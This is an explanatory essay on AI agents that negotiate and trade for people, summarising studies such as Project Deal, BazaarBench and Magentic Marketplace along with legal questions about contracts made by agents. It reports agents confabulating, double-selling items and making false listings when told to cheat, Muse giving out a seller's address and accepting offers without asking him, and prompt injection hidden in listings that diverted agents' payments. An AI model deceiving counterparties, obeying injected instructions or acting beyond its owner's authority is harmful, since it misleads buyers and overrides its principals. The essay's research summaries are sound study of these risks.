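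The invention seems to have done no harm among colleagues. It would matter more between strangers, because a buyer's agent often has little information beyond what the seller's agent writes.

### Inventing, lying and playing a part

An agent that *confabulates* fills a gap with a plausible but unsupported detail, without intending to mislead. An agent that lies for advantage says something that contradicts its own information to get a better deal. An agent that plays a human role talks as if it had a body, a home and a busy week, which comes easily to a model trained on human writing.

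The agent's claim about moving house looks like confabulation from playing a human role. The day with the dog was free, so the excuse could not have won a better price. Software gave the agents their turns in random order, so being busy can't have caused any delay. The excuse may have made the agent seem more polite, but imitation is enough to explain it, since people often open late replies this way.

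Claude had done something similar as the shopkeeper in Project Vend, where Anthropic says it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. But in Project Deal, Mikaela's agent wrote about "my human" and said the ping-pong balls were a gift for Claude, so the model could also speak as an AI agent.

A false statement can mislead whatever the reason for it. The dog's owner might have wanted to know whether her dog would spend the day among unpacked boxes, and the agent's message would have misled her. Anthropic says in a footnote that these made-up statements illustrate the risks of using such a system outside an experiment without more safeguards.

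The honesty of Rowan's agent is harder to judge. While haggling over the folding bike, it pleaded "I ain't got much", although it had already said it could spend up to $100. Rowan had asked for a cowboy down on his luck, and anyone reading the exchange could see that it was an act. Without the cowboy persona, the same plea would be a misleading claim about how much the buyer could spend, made to lower the price. A researcher can tell a lie from an act or a slip only by knowing what information the agent had and what it stood to gain.

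### Conditions missing from the office market

Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The traders were colleagues who handed over their goods in person. If an agent had advertised a snowboard that didn't exist, the seller it represented would have had to explain this to a coworker.

The market also closed after a week, which left agents little time to build or lose a good reputation. Everyone traded as a private person, so no company was adjusting its agent to sell more. Anthropic reports no attempts to cheat. By contrast, PYMNTS reports that Wall Street Journal reporters testing an AI shop talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

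### Promising one tablet to two buyers

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market that included several of these missing conditions. Its agents traded with strangers for weeks and could rate one another, and in some runs a group of them had orders to cheat. Each market had 100 agents, each representing an invented person with goods from a public eBay sample, something to buy, and price limits.

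Three such markets ran for 30 simulated days, each on a single model. The researchers then made copies of each market. In each copy, one of five models controlled the same 20 agents for another week, while the other 80 carried on as before. Within each market, every tested model started with the same people, goods and unfinished business. Each combination of market, model and instructions ran only once, so small differences between models may be luck.

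The simulator recorded each item's owner and condition, so the researchers could check the agents' claims. They note that Project Deal had no such check.

The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe their condition truthfully. All five models still tried to promise the same item to several buyers, which happened with 71 items. For example, a seller running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 promised a tablet to two buyers when it had only one. Agents overstated an item's condition much less often, in nine cases.

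Promising the same item to more than one buyer looks more like bad record-keeping than dishonesty. The simulated platform didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so the seller had to keep track of its promises, and each negotiation could look reasonable on its own. But carelessness may not explain every case, because agents considered or planned a double promise for 52 items in their recorded reasoning. A platform could prevent many double promises by reserving items automatically.

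In another set of runs, the tested agents had to complete at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three days. The number of items they tried to promise twice rose from 71 to 107, while the number of deals they made rose from 1,457 to 1,921. If double promises had risen only in proportion to deals, there would have been about 94, so the extra trading accounts for roughly two thirds of the increase.

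Finally, the researchers told the 20 agents to make money at other traders' expense, including through dishonest listings. In some of the tested sellers' deals, both sides confirmed the deal as complete even though the item was unavailable or its condition overstated. Such cases rose from 15.4% of all the deals these sellers had committed to (141 of 916) to 33.4% (370 of 1,109).

| Tested model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
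|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |

GPT-5.4 accounts for much of the rise. Without it, the share rises from 15.8% to 24.4%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini hardly changed. GPT-5.5 rarely tried to overstate an item's condition or list one it didn't own, with 12 attempts under ordinary instructions and five when told to cheat. GPT-5.4-mini's steady rate is not a sign of honesty, because it listed 22 items it didn't own under each set of instructions.

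When the agents had orders to cheat, their attempts to lie for advantage by overstating an item's condition rose from nine to 1,056. Attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose only from 71 to 116, because the agents already did this often without meaning to be dishonest. A buyer would find these two problems hard to tell apart. More honest models would help with false descriptions, but preventing double promises also requires better record-keeping.

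In the simulation, instructions to cheat raised average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per tested agent, mostly through sales of items the sellers had never held. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results, assuming that any inspection before the buyer confirmed would reveal the fault and that the buyer would refuse the item. Earnings were then almost the same, at $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to cheat.

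Buyers in Project Deal could inspect their goods at the party at the end, which may have protected them more than the agents' honesty did. Buyers can't inspect goods sent by post until they are delivered. None of the five tested models was a Claude model, so these rates don't measure how often Claude would behave this way.

Strangers who trade online usually rely on reputation. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) argues that most research on deceptive agents either diagnoses the behaviour or tries to change the model, and neglects the incentives a marketplace operator controls. It proposes that the operator set reputation penalties. Agents in BazaarBench could rate and report one another, and cheating still raised earnings over seven days. But a week may be too short for bad ratings to reduce a seller's earnings.

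### Knowing a limit without revealing it

An honest agent can still keep information private, and it has to if it is to negotiate well. Suppose Hana would pay up to $40 for a lamp and Ivo would sell it for as little as $20. Hana's agent needs to know her limit, because otherwise it may refuse to pay $35 or agree to pay $45. But if Ivo's agent learns her limit, it can hold out for $39, which would give Ivo $19 of the $20 between their limits.

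Hana's agent therefore has to use the number in every decision without revealing it. Some agents fail at this. In Zhu and Sun's study, some simulated buyers told sellers their budgets.

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make more deals when everyone's limits are public. Their opening example is Project Deal. They ran games with ten models, keeping the rules of each game fixed and changing only what the agents knew about one another.

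One game was an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer knew what the good was worth to it, and each seller knew its own cost. All six named a price at the same time and couldn't revise it. The software matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price, and trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was too low.

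Suppose a buyer values the good at $80 and the seller's cost is $40. If neither knows the other's figure exactly, the buyer might bid $65, the seller might ask $55, and they might trade at $60. If each knows the other's figure, the buyer may bid only $45 because the seller would still profit, and the seller may ask $75 because the buyer would still gain. They then fail to trade and lose the $40 gain they could have shared.

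In the experiment, markets of Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when the agents had only a ranking of the buyers by value and the sellers by cost, but 64.1% when they had everyone's exact values and costs. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but some pairs didn't trade because the buyer bid less than the seller asked. With all ten models, full disclosure led sellers to ask for more above their costs.

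In a second game, two agents who valued goods differently could talk before agreeing on an exchange. Knowing the exact values helped some models and hurt others. The table shows the share of the possible gains that agents achieved when they knew only the rankings and when they knew the exact values.

| Game | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
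| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

Models that already found nearly all the gains using only rankings benefited little from exact values, and some used the numbers to demand more for themselves. Models that had been missing good trades found better ones with exact values. When the researchers raised the number of goods from two to ten, exact values improved the results of nine models and left the tenth almost unchanged. Project Deal had hundreds of items, so its agents might have gained from telling each other more about what people liked, though not necessarily about their price limits.

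A third game, over the price of a single item, shows what can happen to the split. Erdogan and colleagues scored each agreement with a formula that gives 1 for an equal division and 0 when one side gets everything:

score = 4 × buyer's gain × seller's gain ÷ (total gain)²

For Hana's lamp, a price of $30 scores 4 × 10 × 10 ÷ 400 = 1, and a price of $39 scores 4 × 1 × 19 ÷ 400 = 0.19. When Grok 4.7 agents could exchange up to six messages, telling them each other's exact limits raised the agreement rate from 80% to 100%. But the average score among agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Sellers took 98.7% of the gains when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did.

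In these comparisons both sides learned each other's limits, but the usual worry is that only one side gives its limit away. The researchers also tested disclosure to one side and found that an informed agent that moved second could still end up with less than its uninformed opponent. So an agent whose limit leaks doesn't always get the worse deal, though it is hard to see why anyone would choose to reveal one.

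A mediator could use everyone's limits without revealing them. In one version of the trading game, a mediator proposed exchanges to increase two agents' total gain, and the agents could accept or refuse. With exact values, this came close to the best possible result. In Project Deal, Anthropic had every seller's minimum price and could have tried something similar, but people would have had to trust the mediator with numbers they wanted to hide from each other.

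The conversations also contain claims similar to the one Rowan's agent made when it offered to "meet in the middle". One GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. Unlike Celine's agent, the other agent objected, and they settled on a more even deal.

### What a buyer's questions give away

Keeping a customer's budget secret may not be enough to hide how much they would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer's agent shop for wireless headphones by talking to a seller's agent. Some buyers' agents received a budget as a number, with strict orders to keep it confidential. Others received only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student who needed headphones for the library or an audiophile with an expensive listening room. Another agent then read the conversation and estimated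 the most the customer would pay.

| Intended limit | Estimate when the agent had a description | Estimate when the agent had a secret number |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

The estimate rose by about $100 for every extra $100 in the intended limit when the agent had a description, but by only $21 when it had a secret number. Agents with a number mostly asked general questions, whatever the budget was. Agents with a description shopped like the person described. The student's agent questioned whether a $90 pair was worth $40 more than a $50 pair, while the audiophile's agent asked about technical details and didn't object to $400.

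Removing the obvious clues made little difference. When the researchers deleted every mention of jobs, hobbies and circumstances from the conversations, the slope was still 0.93. When they instead removed words about money from the original descriptions, the slope fell to 0.85. Alavi and Nozari conclude that telling an agent to keep a secret can't prevent this leak, because the agent reveals its customer's means by shopping as that customer would.

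That conclusion is plausible, but the slope of 1.00 makes the experiment look closer to a real market than it was. The customers were invented, and the researchers decided what each would pay. Every agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may partly reflect assumptions about students and audiophiles that copies of one model share. Individual estimates were off by $48 on average. The study measured how much a seller could learn, but nobody used the estimates to set a price, so it didn't measure how much a buyer would lose.

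If the effect holds for real customers, those who tell their agents more may get better results but also have more of their private information revealed. Project Swap fell short mainly because agents had too little information about the people they represented, and the obvious remedy is a longer interview. Alavi and Nozari suggest putting an intermediary between buyer and seller to turn a personal description into a generic request, which would protect the buyer but make the search less personal.

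Project Deal's agents knew their employees' price limits and personal wishes. But the median price was only $12, so a seller's agent that worked out a buyer's exact limit would rarely have gained much.

### Instructions hidden in a listing

Besides reading what the buyer's agent writes, the seller can write things meant to change what that agent does. Anthropic warns that competing directly for AI agents' attention could become a powerful tool and may benefit people as little as competing for human attention online has.

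The crudest method is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as text, and it can mistake one for the other. For example, a restaurant's description might contain a fake system notice telling customers' agents to choose that restaurant. Anthropic also mentions *jailbreaking*, which it describes as getting agents to reveal information they shouldn't. In a market, that could include a reservation price.

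In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks in a simulated market they had built. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors and dealt with agents representing the businesses. Some businesses used false awards, made-up reviews or scare stories about competitors, and others used prompt injection.

InfoQ (2025) reports that under prompt injection, agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the business manipulating them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generally resisted, but strong injections still affected its payments. False credentials and popularity claims also swayed the two smaller models. These models are old, and current ones may resist these attacks better.

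The Microsoft experiment also found weaknesses that a seller could exploit without writing anything false. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Project Deal avoided this by giving agents their turns at random. In a market without random turns, companies could profit more from a faster agent than from better goods.

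Having many more options can also hurt buyers. When Bansal and colleagues gave agents a hundred search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses in both cases.

### Descriptions written to win over agents

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment without attackers, studied a market in data tools, which are programs that an AI agent can call to look something up. The researchers took ten real tools advertised as sources of Amazon data and ten for Instagram. Before the market opened, they ran every tool on every target, so they knew which tools could answer each of the 360 questions per platform.

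Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description in each of 19 rounds, using up to 300 characters. The agent saw the original description, a real sample of the tool's output, its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only goal was to get its tool selected more often. The instructions neither encouraged exaggeration nor called for honesty. The buyers were two coding agents, running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to choose a tool from the descriptions alone.

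In all 20 markets, sellers claimed more and more in their descriptions, including data that their tools usually failed to return. The researchers call this *toolflation*, because each claim is worth less as claims multiply. It stayed mild with four of the five seller models. In those 16 markets, buyers remained about as successful as before, and in 11 they did slightly better by the end. A seller that rewrites its description for agents may simply describe its product more fully, which helps buyers choose.

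Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash went much further, copying the wording of the most popular descriptions until the tools looked alike. Buyers then mostly took whichever tool came first in a randomly ordered list. On Amazon, their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would have achieved by picking at random. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%. One of the Amazon tools was a database of seller contacts that couldn't answer any of the questions, and buyers chose it only when its seller described it as a product scraper.

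Tang and colleagues measured dishonesty separately from inaccuracy. They counted a claim as inaccurate if the tool failed to return that kind of data for most targets, which a seller might not have known, and as unsupported if the seller's sample of output contradicted it. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half the claims were unsupported. That is much closer to lying for advantage than the invented house move was, because the agent had evidence against its claims and could win customers by ignoring it.

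Adding one sentence that asked seller agents to claim only what their tools returned made the problem mild with Gemini 3.8 Flash too. Telling them that revenue depended entirely on being selected made it worse. But a seller writes its own agent's instructions and may prefer to leave out the limit on claims. Such an instruction may not always work, either. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which merchant agents competing with a rival invented product features even when told to be honest.

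The market was unusually easy to corrupt because buyers had no memory, reviews or brand names to guide them. Each question went to a fresh session, so a buyer that had picked a useless tool wouldn't know to avoid it the next time. The researchers left these out to isolate the effect of the descriptions. A real store would give buyers more protection.

They suggest that a store could publish its own records of what each tool returns, next to the seller's claims. That suits software, which the store can observe every time it runs. A second-hand market has no comparable record of a ten-year-old folding bike, so a buyer's agent would have to rely on photographs, the seller's past dealings or someone who inspects the bike in person.

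## Whether unequal agents would make people more unequal

In Microsoft's simulated market, false credentials swayed the smaller models, so a weak agent can cost its owner more than a few dollars lost in haggling. Anthropic asks whether differences between agents will "reinforce, or even compound, existing economic inequalities". It leaves the question open, but the worry behind it rests on an argument with five premises.

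1. AI agents differ in quality.
2. People with better agents get better deals.
3. The better agents go to people who can pay for them.
4. People with worse agents don't notice, so they don't switch.
5. Nothing else closes the gap.

Conclusion: markets in which agents trade for people add to economic inequality.

Project Deal didn't test whether richer people would get better agents. Anthropic assigned the models at random, so an employee's wealth didn't affect their chance of getting Haiku. The experiment made some people better off than others, but it didn't favour the rich. The effect on inequality depends heavily on who gets the better agents. If poorer people tended to have them, the same bargaining advantage would reduce inequality.

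### Where a better agent pays off

Companies already sell different amounts of AI at different prices. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that OpenAI has monthly plans at $20, $200 and $500, and that the most expensive has the highest usage allowance. A larger allowance could matter in a market even if everyone used the same model, because an agent that can send more messages can approach more sellers.

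Agents may still differ less than human negotiators do. The best human negotiators can charge high fees partly because they are scarce, but a company can copy its best agent at almost no cost. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect each further improvement in an agent to add less to its results.

Project Deal's price gap of two or three dollars an item is part of the evidence that better agents get better deals. Such a gap can arise only where people negotiate, and most everyday purchases, such as groceries, have posted prices. Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year, including $2,000 on things with negotiable prices. If a weak agent overpays by 12% on those, the household loses $240, or about half a percent of its spending.

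But the purchases that people do negotiate can be very large, such as houses, used cars and building work, and people also negotiate their salaries. Paying 1% too much for a $400,000 house costs $4,000, which is more than that household would lose on smaller things in sixteen years.

An agent can also give its owner an edge over shoppers without one where the price is fixed. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) describes a test by The Verge on The RealReal, a resale site for luxury goods that lets shoppers reserve an item for twenty minutes. Meta's agent, Muse, kept renewing its reservations on ten products for hours without buying any, which temporarily stopped other shoppers from getting one-of-a-kind items.

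The number of negotiations may also grow. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them Google DeepMind researchers, predict "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with the automated trading of shares in fractions of a second. They worry that more deals would give differences between agents more chances to add up. At Project Deal's average gap of about $2.57, someone with a weak agent would lose about $13 over five deals and almost $1,300 over five hundred.

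### Who can afford the best agent

New AI abilities are expensive at first. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by 66% a quarter just after a score was first reached, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. While the premium lasts, people with more money are more likely to have the best agent.

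The premium doesn't last long. On average, the cost of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. If the price of agents fell as fast, one that cost $100 a month would cost under $8 a month after one year and about 60 cents a month after two.

Consumer agents have become cheaper too. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in late September 2026. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, who had previously needed a $100 plan. OpenAI attributes this to more efficient models, including GPT-6.2 Sol, which it says costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Meta's Muse will fill in forms, make reservations and pay bills for free (*Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence*, 2026).

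These prices are a strong objection to the idea that only the rich will have good agents, but they may not last. A reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are paying part of each user's bill. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn through $45 billion in 2026. If investors stopped covering such losses, cheap agents could become more expensive or worse. The benchmarks also measure skill at physics questions and chess rather than at buying a used bike.

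Even when everyone can afford a better agent, it may be worth buying only for large deals. Suppose an upgrade costs $200 and lowers the buyer's price by 1%. It is worth buying for a $400,000 house, where it saves $4,000, but not for a $5,000 car, where it saves $50. Richer people make more large deals, so they would have the stronger agent more often, even if everyone chose sensibly. Shahidi and colleagues think agent prices might rise with the stakes in this way if more computing power makes an agent perform better.

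### Switching without noticing a loss

Project Deal's survey was too small to settle the fourth premise, but few people could detect a gap of two or three dollars from a handful of their own deals.

People may be able to learn which agents are better without first getting a bad deal, just as drivers learn which cars are safe from published crash tests. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for reliable information about agents, both from benchmarks and by word of mouth, though they warn that companies may tune their agents to the tests. *E-Commerce Bench* already ranks eighteen models by how well they haggle with suppliers.

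A ranking of models helps only people who know which model their agent is using. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that sends different Dots tasks to different models, including some that use less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, then its best model. Someone might choose an agent because its best model tops the rankings, without knowing that a cheaper model is selling their bike.

A person may have a weak agent because they don't notice that it's weak or because they can't pay for a better one, and these two causes affect inequality differently. If every agent were free and some people didn't know which was best, the badly informed would lose out, whether rich or poor. That would widen the gap between rich and poor only if richer people knew more about agents. They may well do, but we can't learn that from an experiment with 69 employees of an AI company.

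### Catching up with a moving target

Competition from *open-weight* models could close the gap without anyone planning it. The developer of such a model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and rival companies can offer it cheaply.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long these models take to catch up with closed ones, which people can use only through their developers' services or partners. He took each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

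Other estimates are less favourable to open models. Epoch AI estimates that they have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Haggling over a particular folding bike is more like a private test, because no developer could have prepared a model for it.

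The richest people could keep an advantage even though a lag of three months, or even ten, seems short. Someone using a free agent in December would have roughly what the richest person could buy in September, but by December the richest person could buy a better one. While Kimi K3.1 Pro was catching up with a score of 337, the best closed model reached 368. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model is close behind the leader at 60% of the price, and that "the gap resets every release cycle".

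Whether this matters depends on whether bargaining rewards relative or absolute quality. Chess rewards relative quality. Under the usual rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64% of the points, whether both are beginners or both are grandmasters. If bargaining worked the same way, a fall in prices that let everyone upgrade at once would leave every disadvantage unchanged. Project Deal gives this view some support, because its two price effects nearly cancel when both sides have Opus.

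But bargaining differs from chess in ways that limit what the better side can win. An agent that sticks to its owner's reservation price can't be talked into a loss. If twenty shops sell the same kettle, a buyer's agent needs only enough skill to compare them, and a shop with a better agent can't charge much more than the others. Any further skill should be worth little. A better agent can win more on a one-off item, such as a ten-year-old folding bike, because the buyer can't get the same thing elsewhere.

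More capable models may also use their advantage less. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the stronger model tended towards an even split. If that holds generally, an agent three months out of date could do almost as well as the latest one.

Falling prices therefore probably shrink the advantage in markets with many similar goods, but much less where each item is unique. A direct test would repeat Project Deal's mixed runs with the best closed model against the best open-weight one, instead of Opus against Haiku. It would not measure the advantage from unreleased models. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so a company that traded with its own could have a longer lead than any subscriber.

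### Things that aren't worth an hour to sell

Economists have a more hopeful argument, which starts from *transaction costs*, which are the time, effort and money it takes to make a deal, on top of the price. They include finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps its word. The title of *The Coasean Singularity?* refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that these costs are central to how people organise firms.

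They also explain why people keep things they don't want. Suppose Petra would sell a lamp for as little as $2 and a colleague would pay up to $16 for it. At a price of $9, each would gain $7. But Petra would have to photograph the lamp, advertise it and answer messages, which would take an hour she values at $15. Selling it would leave her $8 worse off, so she keeps it.

In Project Deal's real run, the interviews took less than four minutes of human attention per deal. At Petra's rate, four minutes cost $1, so an agent that sells the lamp for $9 leaves her $6 better off. A weaker agent that gets $2.68 less still leaves her $3.32 better off, but someone with the stronger agent gains almost twice as much.

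Agents could therefore make everyone richer and still widen the gap between people. This doesn't refute Anthropic's worry, because Petra is still worse off with a weak agent than with a strong one, but she is better off than she would be with no agent.

People already bargain unequally without AI agents. Most people buy a house perhaps once a decade, often from or through someone who sells houses every week. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent drawing on millions of past transactions could give every user the bargaining power of a frequent trader. It could also avoid mistakes that companies now profit from, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't match how much the user calls. The rich can already hire brokers and lawyers, so a cheap agent could be most useful to people who can't. Project Deal can't show whether even Haiku narrowed the gap between good and bad hagglers, because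 no employees haggled for themselves.

But lower transaction costs also leave some people worse off. Someone short of money may already be selling lamps without an agent, and would face more competition once agents helped everyone else sell theirs. The time saved is also worth more in dollars to people with high wages. Shahidi and colleagues add that markets can become congested when taking part requires little effort. For example, AI-written job applications can flood employers and make good candidates harder to find.

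Shahidi and colleagues also recall that the internet largely failed to eliminate price differences for the same product, though many economists had expected it to because it made comparing shops so easy. Companies may respond to capable agents by making their prices harder to compare, and may also use what agents reveal about their owners to charge each customer a different price. The researchers consider the overall effect on people's welfare an open empirical question, and stress that a more efficient market can still divide its gains unfairly.

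### Whose interests the agent serves

Agents can be unequal in ways other than quality. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which a user takes from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a marketplace supplies as a bowling alley supplies shoes. A bring-your-own agent is more likely to follow its user's preferences and can compare rival shops, but the user may have to pay for it, and a marketplace might block it. A bowling-shoe agent is easy to use and works smoothly with the marketplace's data, but it may steer the user towards whatever earns the marketplace most.

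If a marketplace gave everybody the same agent, nobody would have the weaker model, which was also true in Project Deal's Runs A and D. But one company would control the agents on both sides of every deal. If it took a commission on each sale, for instance, it would have a reason to prefer agents that agree quickly and at high prices.

Providers of free agents also have to earn money. Shahidi and colleagues expect some to rely on advertising, or to offer a limited free version alongside a full one for subscribers. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. That promise doesn't settle whose products an agent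 will favour when it shops.

Inequality could therefore take a form that Project Deal didn't test. Rich and poor people might have equally skilful agents, but a paid agent would work only for its user, while a free one would also work for a sponsor. In Salvi and colleagues' bookselling experiment, most people whom the chatbot had steered towards sponsored books didn't notice any bias. Cheaper models wouldn't solve this, because the problem would be the free agent's instructions.

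### Equal budgets and the envy test

Tomašev and colleagues propose changing the market instead of the agents. They draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined a fair division of resources as an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money. In their version, each user receives the same amount of virtual currency, and their agents bid for things such as computing power, access to data or a place at the front of a queue.

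The result should pass Dworkin's *envy test*, meaning that nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover money than their own. Suppose Lena and Omar each start with 100 credits. An hour on a fast computer costs 60 and access to a database costs 40. Lena's agent buys the computer time and keeps 40 credits, while Omar's buys the database access and keeps 60. If Lena had preferred Omar's result, her agent could have bought the database access instead, because they had the same budget and faced the same prices. As long as each agent chooses what its user likes best, neither user has a reason to envy the other.

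That condition is hard to meet when some agents are better than others. If Omar needed the computer but his agent misunderstood him, he will envy Lena even though they had equal budgets. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that stronger agents may bid more cleverly or make better use of what they buy. They also note that the auction excludes people who have no agent or don't want one, and that a fairer division can reduce the total benefit.

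Everyone in Project Deal had $100 to spend, but people with Haiku agents still paid more and sold for less. The participants also owned different things, so they were not equal in Dworkin's sense, but an equal budget doesn't stop one agent from out-haggling another. Charging all buyers the same price would do more to reduce that disadvantage, because there would be nothing to haggle over. A common price would suit computing time, which comes in identical hours, better than second-hand bikes.

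### Agents now on sale

Many people now have access to personal agents that can spend money. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts a user connects. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

Muse has already bargained over second-hand goods. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how it handled a Facebook Marketplace listing for Matt Robb, a technology reviewer. Muse negotiated a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. Robb said that Muse accepted low offers without asking him, according to a Guardian report cited in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).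 Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Robb had unintentionally given Muse permission.

The buyer had no agent of his own and thought he was writing to Robb himself, not to an agent. He seems to have got a good price before the sale fell through. In The Verge's test, Muse dealt with a shop's website. OpenAI plans to let teams of dots collaborate on the same work, whereas Project Deal's agents bargained for different owners.

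Two people's agents could already bargain with each other, since a Marketplace buyer could ask Muse to write to a seller who also uses it. For now this should be rare. If a random 10 million of the roughly 380 million people in the United States and Canada had such an agent, both the buyer and the seller would have one in about 1 of every 1,400 sales. If half the population had one, both sides would have an agent in a quarter of sales, and only one side would in half of sales.

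## Who is bound by a deal that two agents make

When two strangers' agents agree on a sale, neither owner may hear about it until the money is due. Anthropic's report on Project Deal warns that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". Whether that is true depends on the legal problem. A buyer may want to know whether the agents made a contract, who is responsible for an agent's mistake or false statement, or what the company that supplied the agent owes her. US law has had an answer to the first question since 1999. A rule that helps someone whose agent simply bargains badly is much harder to find.

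### Contracts that no human has read

The main US rule is section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), under which two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted the act for states to adopt, and nearly every state has adopted it in some form, including California, where Project Deal took place. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* and the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions* contain the same rule, word for word.

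The Act defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Claude fits that definition when it negotiates the sale of a bike.

A contract normally requires both sides to intend one. The commissioners explain in their official comments that when a machine makes the deal, the intention comes from programming and using the machine. Someone who tells an agent to buy a bike for up to $100 has already shown the necessary intention, even though she doesn't know which bike it will find.

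The commissioners mostly had simpler software in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer within preset limits. But they foresaw that AI might let electronic agents act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A court could therefore apply section 14 to Claude without a new statute. Someone who wanted to get out of a deal could still argue that an agent that chooses its own opening bid is very different from a computer that orders parts automatically.

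The Act removes only one objection to a contract, and it applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from the circumstances. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and whether a promise is enforceable. For example, the free day with a dog would probably not have been a contract even if the two employees had arranged it themselves, because US courts generally don't enforce a promise to give something for nothing.

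The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a more recent text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. Under the Model Law, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed the steps that led to it (UNCITRAL, 2025). The law explicitly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can respond differently to the same input, as Claude does. Unless the two sides have agreed on another procedure, whatever the system does counts as the act of the person using it for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

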